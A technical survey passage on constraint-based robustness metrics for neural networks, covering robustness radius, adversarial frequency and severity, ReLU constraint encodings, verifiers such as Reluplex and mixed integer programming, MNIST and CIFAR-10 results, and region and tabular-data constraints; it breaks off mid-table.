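# Constraint-based robustness metrics for neural networks over regions of inputs

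## Points, regions and what a robustness metric asserts

A robustness metric measures how stable a neural network's outputs are when its inputs change slightly. Most metrics are pointwise, meaning they examine the inputs close to each test input, such as a photograph, and average the results over the test set. Others apply to a whole region of inputs, such as every image with pixel values between 0 and 1. We compare the region metrics by the inputs they cover, the failures that a good result rules out, and the computing time each metric takes. We use the same toy network throughout, which is small enough to solve by hand.

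### Scores, labels and distances

A classifier is a function that takes a vector of numbers x (for an image, its pixel values) and returns a score for each of several classes. The class with the highest score is the label, written label(x). A neural network computes the scores in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

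*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) calls a ReLU active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. A ReLU is linear in either state, so fixing the state of every ReLU makes the whole network linear. The full network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that the input space splits into cells with one linear formula in each. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, a network that takes two inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 and outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂). The output is 2x₁ where x₁ is at least x₂, and x₁ + x₂ everywhere else. A network with k ReLUs can have up to 2^k combinations of states, so a solver that goes through them case by case may face that many linear problems.

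Two numbers describe how decisively a classifier picks its label. The margin is the top score minus the runner-up's. Confidence comes from the softmax function, which turns scores s₁, …, s_m into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(s)ᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_m))

From here on, confidence means the softmax value of the winning class. The same margin can correspond to different confidences. With two classes and scores 2 and 0, the margin is 2 and the confidence is 0.88. Adding eight more classes with score 0 leaves the margin at 2 but lowers the confidence to 0.45. The literature uses the word "confidence" inconsistently. Katz and colleagues use it for the raw score, and Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, define a "class confidence" that equals the margin when that class wins.

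"Slightly" needs a distance. The most common one in this field is the L-infinity distance, the largest change in any single coordinate:

d(x, y) = maxᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

The perturbation limit ε is the largest distance a metric considers. Under the L-infinity distance, the inputs y within ε of x form a box. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write this box as one pair of linear constraints per coordinate, −ε ≤ xᵢ − yᵢ ≤ ε, which is convenient for solvers. Two other common choices are the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes, and the L2 distance, or ordinary Euclidean distance. If every pixel of a 784-pixel image moves by 0.1, the L-infinity distance is 0.1, the L2 distance 2.8 and the L1 distance 78.4, so a value of ε means little unless the norm is given. It is harder to say whether any of these distances matches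 what a person would call a small change. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) acknowledge this difficulty in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* and use the standard norms for consistency with earlier work.

### Local robustness and the robustness radius

An adversarial example for x is an input close to x that gets a different label. Local robustness at x means that there are none within ε:

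for every y: if d(x, y) ≤ ε, then label(y) = label(x)

Here x is fixed and only y varies. Tjeng and colleagues compare label(y) with the true label of x instead of the network's label for x. If the network misclassifies x, it automatically fails their definition of robustness at x, but it can still be robust there under the formula above.

The formula gives a yes or no for one ε. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, define the quantity behind all those answers, the robustness radius:

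ρ(x) = inf { ε ≥ 0 : some y with d(x, y) ≤ ε has label(y) ≠ label(x) }

This is the distance from x to the nearest input with another label. The definition uses an infimum ("inf") because the distances to such inputs may approach a lower limit without reaching it. The network is locally robust at x for every ε below ρ(x) and for none above it. The radius can be used to compute statistics over many inputs, such as the adversarial frequency, which is the share of inputs whose radius is at most ε.

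The toy network has one input x, between −4 and 4, and two classes, A and B. Class A gets the score x and class B always gets 0; a tie goes to A. The perturbation limit is ε = 1.5. Athavale and colleagues use the same scores and the same ε in a short proof. With a single input the L1, L2 and L-infinity distances are all just |x − y|. From a positive x, the nearest inputs with label B lie immediately below 0. From a negative x, the nearest input with label A is 0 itself. So

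ρ(x) = |x|

At x = 2 the radius is larger than 1.5, and the network is locally robust because every input from 0.5 to 3.5 gets label A. But those inputs are not all as robust themselves, since the input 0.5, at the edge of the interval, has a radius of only 0.5. A pointwise result establishes the labels around one input, but not how close its neighbours are to a boundary. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen similarly point out that robustness in any number of checked neighbourhoods around test inputs does not imply robustness in unchecked ones.

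### What attacks and verifiers prove

Nobody can read the radius of a realistic network off its formula. Two kinds of program bound it, from opposite sides.

An attack searches for an adversarial example, usually by following the gradient of the network's scores or loss. The distance to any example it finds is an upper bound on the radius. On the toy network, an attack that starts from x = 2 and ends at −0.5 shows that ρ(2) ≤ 2.5. The true value is 2, but we can't tell from the attack how loose the bound is. An attack that finds no adversarial example doesn't prove that none exists, because, as Carlini and colleagues explain, gradient descent finds a local minimum, and a closer adversarial example may lie in another direction.

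A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds on the whole set. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) treats the verifier as a function with three possible results: proved, counterexample found, or inconclusive. A sound verifier returns "proved" only when the property holds. If a sound verifier proves that the label does not change within 1.6 of x = 2, then ρ(2) ≥ 1.6, and no attack can find a label change within that distance. This proves that the network is robust at x = 2 for ε = 1.5, even though the exact radius is still unknown.

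Soundness alone is a weak requirement, since a program that always returned "inconclusive" would meet it. In practice, inconclusive results mostly come from approximation. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes lower and upper bounds through the network one operation at a time. For the two-input network from earlier, the claim that the output never exceeds 2.5 is true, since the real maximum is 2. Interval arithmetic finds that the first ReLU gives at most 2 and the second at most 1, so it bounds the output at 3. The two ReLUs can't reach these maxima together, because the first needs x₂ = 1 and the second needs x₂ = 0, but the method misses this because it bounds each ReLU separately. An upper bound of 3 neither proves nor refutes the claim, so the result is inconclusive.

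The proof succeeds if we split the inputs. For x₂ between 0 and 0.5, the two ReLUs give at most 1.5 and 1; for x₂ between 0.5 and 1, they give at most 2 and 0.5. Both halves therefore stay within 2.5. Alternating between bounding and splitting is called branch and bound, and *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) presents it as the standard way to make an incomplete verifier complete. Given enough time, a complete verifier proves or refutes every case. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) explains that a "no" from a complete verifier means an adversarial example exists, while a "no" from an incomplete one leaves the question open. Tjeng and colleagues note that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, except that a longer limit will resolve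 more cases.

With a complete verifier, one can approximate the radius by binary search. Carlini and colleagues start with 0 as the lower end and the distance found by an attack as the upper end, then repeatedly query the verifier at the midpoint until the gap is below 0.001. For x = 2 on the toy network, the search might start with the range from 0 to 2.5. The verifier proves robustness at 1.25 and then at 1.875, which raises the lower end each time. At 2.1875 it returns a counterexample, which lowers the upper end.

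For a whole test set, Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, similarly bound the share of truly robust inputs from below by the share that a verifier certifies and from above by one minus the share on which an attack succeeds. A wide gap between the bounds can mean a weak attack, a loose verifier or both. All of this assumes bug-free code and exact arithmetic. *SoundnessBench* (2024) deals with bugs that break soundness in practice, and Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that a proof about exact numbers need not hold for the deployed floating-point network.

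### Three choices behind every metric

Defining any robustness metric means choosing which inputs it covers, what counts as a failure, and how it combines the failures into one result.

The inputs may be a small box around one test point, a collection of such boxes, or a region R defined by explicit constraints without reference to any data point. They may also be random draws from a distribution, in which case the distribution is part of the metric.

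A failure may be a change of label, or a change in some score by more than an output tolerance η. Katz and colleagues use the change in score to define robustness over a region. A failure may also be defined on a single output, without comparing it to another. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, specify a property by one condition on the inputs and one on the outputs, for example that inputs between 0 and 1 should never produce a negative output.

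Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, sorts existing measures by the question they answer. Three questions concern the worst case: whether an adversarial example exists within ε, how large ε can get before one does, and which allowed perturbation causes the greatest loss. The fourth is how probable an adversarial example is under random perturbation.

Four logical forms cover most of the metrics in use:

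| In words | Written out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| For all y near this x | for all y: d(x, y) ≤ ε implies label(y) = label(x) | yes or no, for one x |
| For all nearby pairs x, y in the region | for all x, y in R: d(x, y) ≤ ε implies label(x) = label(y) | yes or no, for all of R |
| The fraction of the region where | volume of {x in R : x fails} ÷ volume of R | a number from 0 to 1 |
| The probability that | Pr[label(y) = label(x)], with y drawn at random near x | a number from 0 to 1, for one x |

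The formulas in the top two rows differ only in whether x is a constant or a variable. When x is a variable, showing a violation takes two runs of the network, so the pair condition is a "two-safety" property and the verifier has to search over both inputs at once. Athavale and colleagues point out that no non-trivial classifier can satisfy the pair condition as written, because inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close together. Usable versions relax the failure condition by allowing small changes in score or by exempting inputs on which the network is undecided.

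One counterexample refutes either of the "for all" statements, but it barely changes the fraction of inputs that fail. A fraction of zero does not rule out failures in a continuous region, because isolated points have no volume. The fraction also requires a definition of failure that applies to a single input. "The output at x is negative" and "the network is not locally robust at x" both qualify, but "x and y get different labels" involves two inputs, so it qualifies only once we specify how to treat y. Marzari and colleagues call the fraction the violation rate and compute it by counting points on a fine grid.

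The fraction is the probability obtained by drawing inputs uniformly from R. Other distributions give other numbers for the same network. The probability in the table is for a single x, and Zhao also gives a version averaged over inputs drawn from the data. When the number is estimated by sampling, the chance that the estimate is wrong is a separate probability. Baluta and colleagues, for example, let the user set that chance in advance.

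The combining rule can reverse a ranking. Baluta and colleagues draw two classifiers around the same input. One has the larger robustness radius but mislabels most inputs between that radius and ε. The other has an adversarial example closer to the input but labels most inputs within ε correctly. The first classifier therefore ranks higher by radius and lower by the share of adversarial examples. Which ranking to prefer depends on where the perturbations come from. Zhao ties worst-case measures to malicious settings, where an opponent picks the perturbation, and probabilistic measures to benign settings, where the perturbation is noise.

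Many published figures combine failures in two steps, with a different rule for each. For example, the certified share of a test set applies a worst-case rule inside the box around each test point, then takes the share of points that pass. "95% robust" can mean that 95% of test images have no adversarial example within ε, or that 95% of a region's volume satisfies some property. These figures are not comparable, because the test images come from the data, whereas a region of all possible images also contains meaningless noise, as Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note of their own metric.

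## Distance to the nearest adversarial example as a system of constraints

In 2016, researchers usually tested a network's robustness with the same attack they had used to train it. They ran the attack on the training images, added the resulting adversarial examples to the training set, and trained a new network. If the attack then found fewer adversarial examples, they concluded that the new network was more robust. Bastani and colleagues objected that the new network may have overfitted to that attack, in which case a different attack might find as many adversarial examples as before. They point to three papers in which researchers tested with their own attacks but not with a more precise one that already existed. A company that wants to know how easily someone could fool its face-recognition login needs a measure that doesn't depend on the choice of attack.

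The robustness radius ρ(x) is such a measure, since it depends only on the network, the input and the norm. We still need a way to compute the radius for an input, and a way to combine the radii of many inputs into a score for the network.

### Adversarial frequency and severity

Bastani and colleagues summarise the radii with two statistics. Both use a perturbation limit ε and inputs x drawn from the data distribution:

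frequency(ε) = Pr[ρ(x) ≤ ε]

severity(ε) = E[ρ(x) | ρ(x) ≤ ε]

Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs with a radius of at most ε. Adversarial severity is the average radius among those inputs, so a smaller value is worse. The average excludes inputs with a radius above ε because the network is already robust to that limit at those inputs. The authors regard frequency as the more important statistic and use severity to separate networks with similar frequencies.

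On the toy network, where ρ(x) = |x|, suppose inputs are uniform between −4 and 4 and ε = 1.5. The inputs with a radius of at most 1.5 lie between −1.5 and 1.5, which is 3 units out of 8, so the frequency is 0.375. Their radii are spread evenly between 0 and 1.5, so the severity is 0.75.

With a finite sample X, the estimators replace the probability with a count and the expectation with an average:

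estimated frequency = (number of x in X with ρ(x) ≤ ε) ÷ (number of x in X)

estimated severity = (sum of ρ(x) over those with ρ(x) ≤ ε) ÷ (number of x in X with ρ(x) ≤ ε)

If the sample is −3, −1, 0.5, 2 and 3.5, two of the five radii, 1 and 0.5, are at most 1.5. The estimated frequency is therefore 0.4, and the estimated severity is (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75. In practice X is the test set. With 10,000 test images and a frequency near 7%, the standard error from sampling is only about 0.26 percentage points, so most of the difficulty is in computing the radii.

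A more robust network can get a worse severity score, as Reviewer 3 pointed out in the NeurIPS reviews of Bastani and colleagues. Take two inputs with radii 0.5 and 1.4, which give a severity of 0.95 at ε = 1.5. If retraining raises 1.4 to 1.6, that input drops out of the average and the severity falls to 0.5, although neither radius has shrunk. The reviewer suggested averaging over all inputs and counting those beyond ε as zero. But then a network whose radii all exceed ε scores 0, the same as a network whose radii are all 0. Averaging min(ρ(x), ε) would work better, because that average can't fall when a radius rises.

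### Each ReLU becomes an either-or

To compute ρ(x), Bastani and colleagues write "the network gives input y the label ℓ" as a list of constraints. There is a variable for every coordinate of y and for every value that the network computes from it. The constraints follow the layers:

- Each weighted sum becomes one linear equation that sets a variable equal to the weighted sum of the previous layer's variables plus a constant. Convolutional layers work the same way.
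- A ReLU with input z and output h becomes an either-or: (z < 0 and h = 0) or (z ≥ 0 and h = z). Max-pooling layers, which output the largest of several values, also need an "or".
- The label becomes one inequality per competing class: the score of ℓ is at least the score of each other class.

Their first theorem is that y has label ℓ exactly when some assignment of values satisfies all these constraints. The distance from x to the nearest input with label ℓ is therefore the smallest t for which some y within t of x satisfies them. ρ(x) is the smallest of these distances over all labels other than label(x).

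The toy network needs ReLUs before it can illustrate this. Its score for class A is y, which equals h₁ − h₂ with h₁ = max(0, y) and h₂ = max(0, −y). From x = 2, the constraints for label B within distance t are:

−t ≤ y − 2 ≤ t

(y < 0 and h₁ = 0) or (y ≥ 0 and h₁ = y)

(−y < 0 and h₂ = 0) or (−y ≥ 0 and h₂ = −y)

0 ≥ h₁ − h₂

The smallest possible t is 2, at y = 0. The tie at 0 goes to A, but the infimum is still ρ(2) = 2.

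Without the two "or" lines, this would be a linear program (minimising a linear quantity under linear equations and inequalities), which standard solvers handle efficiently. Linear constraints joined by "and" always describe a convex set, one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. An "or" can join two separate pieces into a non-convex set, and a solver may have to try exponentially many combinations of pieces one by one.

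There is probably no way around this in general. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, present a proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves them all in polynomial time. The proof turns 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses over true-or-false variables. Each clause requires at least one of three terms to be true, where a term is a variable or its negation. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU evaluates a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

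clause = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The result is 1 if any of the three terms is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The sum over n clauses is n exactly when the formula is true, so a fast way to decide whether the network can output n would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The question also closely resembles a robustness query, since the inputs fill the box within 0.5 of the point (0.5, …, 0.5).

The published proof has gaps. Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction has to rule out values such as 0.5. Katz and colleagues require max(0, c − x) + max(0, x − 1 + c), where c is a small constant, to lie between 0 and c. But x = 0.5 gives 0, which the condition allows. The condition x − max(0, 2x − 1) = 0 does work, because only 0 and 1 satisfy it in the range from 0 to 1. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) points out that the argument that solutions are quick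 to check also has a gap, because a real-valued input may need unlimited space to write down. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs both halves of the proof and shows that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

### Searching one linear piece

Bastani and colleagues make the problem tractable by keeping one alternative from each "or". They run the network on x, record the state of every ReLU, and consider only inputs y that leave all ReLUs in those states. For a ReLU with input z and output h, the rule is:

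if z ≤ 0 at x, require z ≤ 0 and h = 0

if z > 0 at x, require z ≥ 0 and h = z

The second version of the preprint and the published paper by Bastani and colleagues both print this formula with the two branches swapped, so that inactive ReLUs pass on their input and active ones output zero. Reviewer 6 pointed out the error before publication. The surrounding text has the correct rule, which is to keep the alternative that x satisfies.

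The remaining inputs form the linear piece around x, where every score is a linear function of y. Finding the nearest input with label ℓ in this piece is a linear program: minimise t subject to −t ≤ yᵢ − xᵢ ≤ t for every coordinate, the ReLU conditions above, and the inequalities for ℓ. On the toy network, the piece around x = 2 is y ≥ 0, and the program returns y = 0 and t = 2, where t is the exact radius.

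The program for a real network is large, so the algorithm adds its constraints lazily. It first solves the program with the equations alone. The solution is then x itself, at distance 0, which violates the inequalities for the target label. The algorithm adds the constraints that the current solution violates and solves again, repeating until there are no violations. The final solution is optimal for the full program because it satisfies all the remaining constraints, and adding them could not lower the minimum. On the MNIST network described below, this reduced the time per image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

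They also search for only one target label, the class with the second-highest score at x. This avoids solving a linear program for each of the other classes, but the nearest decision boundary may belong to a different class, because a lower-scoring class may close the gap to the top score faster as the input changes.

Earlier work had attributed adversarial examples to the linear behaviour of networks, and this was the argument for staying inside one linear piece. Reviewer 2 replied that a network may be approximately linear over a much larger region than the one where it is exactly linear. Reviewer 4 said that adversarial perturbations often still work when multiplied by a fairly large constant, which suggests that many adversarial examples lie outside the piece.

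### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The main experiment used LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Bastani and colleagues measured distance in brightness steps, which they call pixels, on a scale from 0 to 255, and set ε to 20, about 8% of the scale. For comparison, they ran an older attack by Szegedy and colleagues, which uses the L-BFGS optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's loss on the target label. They then fine-tuned LeNet for one or two rounds on adversarial examples from each method, and measured the original and the four fine-tuned networks with both methods.

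| Network | Accuracy | Frequency by L-BFGS | Frequency by linear program | Severity by L-BFGS | Severity by linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuned on L-BFGS examples, 1 round | 99.14% | 1.02% | 6.89% | 11.0 | 12.3 |
| Fine-tuned on L-BFGS examples, 2 rounds | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuned on linear-program examples, 1 round | 99.17% | 1.18% | 5.40% | 12.8 | 12.2 |
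| Fine-tuned on linear-program examples, 2 rounds | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% | 12.2 | 11.7 |

The frequency measured for the original network depended on the attack. The linear program found 7.15% of images vulnerable, more than five times the 1.32% found by L-BFGS, although it searched only one piece per image. A third attack, which takes a single step of size 20 along the signs of the loss gradient, found one adversarial example in the 10,000 test images, or 0.01%.

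The fine-tuned networks show the suspected overfitting. Two rounds of fine-tuning on L-BFGS examples reduced the frequency by a quarter when measured with L-BFGS, but only from 7.15% to 6.97% when measured with the linear program. Two rounds on linear-program examples reduced it to 5.03% when measured with the linear program and 1.12% with L-BFGS, so this improvement partly carried over to L-BFGS.

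The two kinds of training example also differed in the margin by which the target label had to win. MNIST brightness values are whole numbers, and rounding a perturbed image can make the network label it correctly again. The linear program's fine-tuning examples had a required margin of 3.0 to prevent this. The margin for L-BFGS was only 0.15, because L-BFGS found far fewer examples when the margin was larger. Some of the benefit of the linear-program examples may come from their larger margin.

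Severity, as measured with the linear program, worsens from 12.4 to 11.7 over two rounds of fine-tuning on linear-program examples, while frequency improves. This could be the defect that Reviewer 3 described. The average of min(ρ(x), 20), which can be calculated from the table, is 19.46 for the original network, 19.47 after two rounds on L-BFGS examples, and 19.58 after two rounds on linear-program examples. This average ranks the three networks in the same order as frequency does.

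The second experiment used a 23-layer network-in-network model on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. At the same ε of 20, 61.5% of images had an adversarial example (the frequency), at an average distance of 2.82 brightness steps (the severity). One round of fine-tuning changed the frequency to 59.6% and the severity to 3.88, while accuracy fell from 91.31% to 90.35%. Computing each radius took 10 to 15 seconds on an eight-core processor. The authors concluded that making this network robust would need new techniques. The experiment did not include a comparison with L-BFGS, as Reviewer 4 complained, so it provides no further evidence about which method measures robustness better.

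### What the estimates prove

The linear program searches only part of the input space and only one target label, so the radius it finds is never below the true one. Like L-BFGS and other attacks, it can therefore miss vulnerable images but can't count a robust image as vulnerable. Before rounding, at least 7.15% of the MNIST test images have an adversarial example within a distance of 20 on the original LeNet.

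Reviewer 6 asked why finding more adversarial examples should mean less bias. Neither method can overcount, so the higher count is closer to the truth. The reviewer also objected that the authors still used their own algorithm to measure ρ. That objection is harder to answer, because each fine-tuned network has the lower frequency when measured with the attack that produced its training examples. The linear program gives a proven lower bound on the true frequency of 6.97% for the network fine-tuned for two rounds on L-BFGS examples, and 5.03% for the network fine-tuned on the linear program's own examples. The second network's true frequency could still be 5.1% or 15%. Showing that it is more robust would require an upper bound on its frequency, which no attack can supply.

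The estimate also depends on how the network computes its scores, as a variant of the toy network shows. Let the score of class A be 1 + max(0, y − 1) − max(0, 1 − y). This still equals y, so every label and true radius stays the same, but the ReLUs now switch at 1 instead of 0. The linear piece around x = 2 is y ≥ 1, which contains no input with label B, so the linear program has no solution and the estimated radius is infinite. The same happens for every x above 1, including those between 1 and 1.5, whose true radius is below ε. Estimated frequency drops from 0.375 to 0.3125, and estimated severity drops from 0.75 to 0.65 because the missed inputs had above-average radii. Estimated severity can also be too high if the program finds an adversarial example within ε but not the nearest one.

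The infinite estimate for x = 2 means only that the piece contains no input with the target label. The input −0.1, outside the piece, has label B. Bastani and colleagues call their method a convex restriction, roughly the opposite of a convex relaxation. A relaxation enlarges the set of allowed values until it is convex, so if the enlarged set contains no adversarial example, the network is robust. A restriction shrinks the set, so an adversarial example may exist even if the smaller set contains none. The method would prove robustness only if the linear programs for all other labels had no solution within ε and the whole box of inputs within ε of x lay inside the piece. Katz and colleagues therefore describe it as verifying only an approximation of the desired property.

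### Exact radii after 2016

The verifier Reluplex postpones the choice between the two alternatives of each "or". It solves the linear part of the problem first, lets ReLU constraints be violated temporarily, and repairs them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repeated repairs fail. Katz and colleagues tested it on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. For one input, it showed that the radius was between 0.025 and 0.05. For another, it proved robustness at every tested ε up to 0.1, but the proof took 6 seconds at ε = 0.01 and about four hours at ε = 0.1. In a larger box, more ReLUs can change state, so there are more cases to split. Carlini and colleagues then applied Reluplex to ten MNIST images, with nine target labels each, to see how much farther away a strong attack's examples were than the nearest ones. Some of these searches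 ran out of time.

Tjeng and colleagues turned the either-or into a form that commercial optimisation software accepts. If the input z of a ReLU is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the following constraints describe its output h exactly:

h ≤ z − l(1 − a), h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≥ 0, a is 0 or 1

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. The problem is then a mixed integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU that can't change state within the box needs no variable a, so tight bounds l and u leave fewer of these variables and make the problem much faster to solve. In one test on an MNIST network, a query took 3.5 seconds on average when the bounds covered only the box around the image, and 58 seconds when they covered all possible images.

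Tjeng and colleagues used this method to determine the exact failure rate of an MNIST classifier for the first time. At ε = 0.1, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, 4.38% of the test images had an adversarial example, and the solver proved that the rest had none. The 2016 comparison did not provide both kinds of result. The method was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding minimum distances, and it could verify properties of networks with over 100,000 ReLUs.

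Other verifiers stay closer to the 2016 idea. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, describes methods that start from the linear piece around x and search neighbouring pieces until they have covered everything within ε. These methods work better than branch and bound for L2 distance, but worse for L-infinity. Exact answers are also possible for other kinds of perturbation, such as changes of any size to at most ε pixels. *FocusBranch* (2026) handles this case and verified 2,799 of 3,189 instances. The share was 99.8% for three pixels and 86.6% for five. Maleki and Adibi note that complete methods still take exponential time in the worst case. The computation needed to run them over a full test set is a separate problem.

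### The curve of frequency against ε

Frequency at one ε is a single point on a curve. On the toy network, the curve is the straight line ε/4, from 0 at ε = 0 to 1 at ε = 4. Reviewer 2 considered the full distribution of distances more informative than frequency and severity, which can both be computed from it. The frequency is the height of the curve at ε, and the severity is the mean of the distances up to ε. Bastani and colleagues also plotted these curves. Two of them cross when distances are measured with L-BFGS, so the ranking of those two networks depends on the chosen ε. The network fine-tuned on linear-program examples is more robust at small ε, and the one fine-tuned on L-BFGS examples is slightly more robust at large ε.

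Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, treats the growth of this curve as an object of study. The theory assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface of dimension m within the input space. If the limit rises from ε to ε + t, some additional share of the data becomes vulnerable. Huang proves that for small t, and under regularity conditions, each part of the data with uniform local geometry contributes a share between two constant multiples of t^γ, where

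γ = (m − d) / β

Here d is the number of directions along the surface in which the radius doesn't change to first order, and β is the power at which it grows in the remaining directions. In the ordinary case d = m − 1 and β = 1, so γ = 1 and the vulnerable share grows in proportion to t. The toy network is an example, with m = 1, d = 0 and growth of t/4. If β is 2 instead, γ is 1/2 and the share grows in proportion to √t, so raising ε by 0.01 adds a share proportional to 0.1. A network tested at a single ε could then look robust even though many more inputs become vulnerable at a slightly larger ε. The theory doesn't include a procedure for measuring γ on a trained network.

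Even an exact curve only summarises the radii of separate inputs, so it guarantees nothing about any particular input outside the test set. It also applies the same ε to every input, but Katz and colleagues point out that a tiny radius may be acceptable for an input close to a legitimate boundary between two classes. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness*, a short summary of their work from 2018, Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues list "robustness properties beyond pointwise robustness" as a subject for future research.

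## Choosing the region of inputs

For images, pointwise results cannot be extended to a whole region by checking more points until the boxes around them fill it. This would take far too many boxes, and it would fail even with unlimited computing time.

### Why local checks can't cover a region

Suppose the region is the unit box, in which each of d coordinates lies between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.05. Under the L-infinity distance, the inputs within 0.05 of a point form a box with sides of length 0.1. Ten of these boxes fit along each coordinate, so 10^d of them cover the region. No arrangement needs fewer, because each box has a volume of 0.1^d and the region has a volume of 1. For d = 4 that is 10,000 boxes, which a verifier could check in under three hours at one second each. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so covering the region would take 10^784 boxes.

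With enough computing power, we could cover a connected region (one that is all in one piece) with finitely many closed boxes, which include their own edges, and check each box locally. If every box passes, all the inputs within any one box have the same label. We can then divide the boxes into those with label A and those with any other label. Each group covers a closed set, because a finite union of closed sets is closed. The two sets don't overlap, because each input has only one label, and together they cover the region. But a connected region can't be divided into two non-empty closed sets that don't overlap, so one group must be empty. This is true whichever label we choose as A, so the whole region has a single label.

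So if a connected region contains two labels, at least one box in every finite cover fails its check. On the toy network, suppose we split the range from −4 to 4 into eight intervals of length 1. Seven pass, and the interval from −1 to 0 fails because 0 has label A and the rest of the interval has label B. With intervals of length 0.1, the failing part shrinks to the interval from −0.1 to 0, but even smaller intervals would not remove it.

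Instead of relaxing the failure condition, we can exclude the boundary from the region. If we remove the inputs strictly between −1 and 1 from the toy network's range, two pieces remain, 2 units apart. At ε = 1.5, any two inputs in this region that lie within ε of each other have the same label, so the network satisfies the pair condition. This holds only if both inputs must belong to the region. If y may lie outside it, x = 1 and y = −0.5 are a counterexample. A specification must therefore state whether the constraints also apply to the perturbed input.

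### Boxes of possible inputs

The simplest region is the full input box. For an MNIST image, the solver receives the network's constraints and 784 pairs of inequalities, 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use this box because there is generally no formal description of the meaningful images. The box contains all of them, so a proof covers every realistic image. A counterexample is harder to interpret because it may consist of two noise images.

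Using the full box also makes verification harder. In the test by Tjeng and colleagues, queries took about 17 times as long when the bounds covered all possible images. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) warn in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* that verifiers based on approximation become much less precise when the input set grows from a small neighbourhood to a global region.

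An operating box has tighter limits, with a separate lower and upper limit for each input. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) defines global robustness over such a box. Such a box suits networks such as ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex. Their five inputs are a distance, two angles and two speeds, so the limits can come from the conditions in which the aircraft operate. A counterexample is then a specific encounter between two aircraft, which an engineer can examine.

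But a box limits each input separately, so it can't exclude impossible combinations of values. The inputs also have different units, and someone has to rescale them before applying a single ε to all of them. The rescaling determines how many feet are treated as equivalent to one degree.

### Relations between the columns of a table

In tabular data, each input is a record, such as a loan application, and each column has a meaning. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of 53 studies, distinguishes three kinds of constraint. Mutability constraints specify which columns an attacker can change, structural constraints limit the types and ranges of values, and the third kind relates columns to each other. Only 13 of the studies handled all three.

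How easily a solver can use a constraint depends on its form. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, give examples from a dataset of phishing links:

- The hostname can't be longer than the whole address. This is a linear inequality, which the solver can use directly.
- If the address contains "http", it must contain a slash. This is an either-or, like a ReLU.

A category such as the type of a payment card usually takes up several columns, one per type, with a 1 in one column and 0 in the others. This "one-hot" encoding needs variables that can only be 0 or 1. Loan records are harder, because the monthly instalment depends on the loan amount, the monthly interest rate r and the term of t months:

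instalment = amount × r(1 + r)^t ÷ ((1 + r)^t − 1)

This formula isn't linear, so a mixed integer program can't include it directly. Fixing r and t makes it linear in the amount, but that would require a separate problem for every combination of rate and term.

The constraints can come from experts or from the data. *CaFA* (2025) extracts rules about which values can't occur together and uses a logic solver to repair records that break them. Either source can be wrong. If a constraint is missing, the solver may return counterexamples that no real system would accept. A constraint that is too strict excludes valid records, so a proof doesn't cover them.

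Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much the handling of constraints matters. One of their datasets contains 1.34 million loans from Lending Club, 20% of which ended in default. They took a tenth of the records, used 60% of these for training and 20% for testing, and trained a network with two hidden layers to predict default. They then ran a gradient attack with ten steps, which could change each rescaled column by at most ε = 0.1. They compared four ways of handling the constraints, averaging over three random seeds:

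| Handling of constraints | Valid records with a changed label | PR-AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 3.7 | 0.105 |
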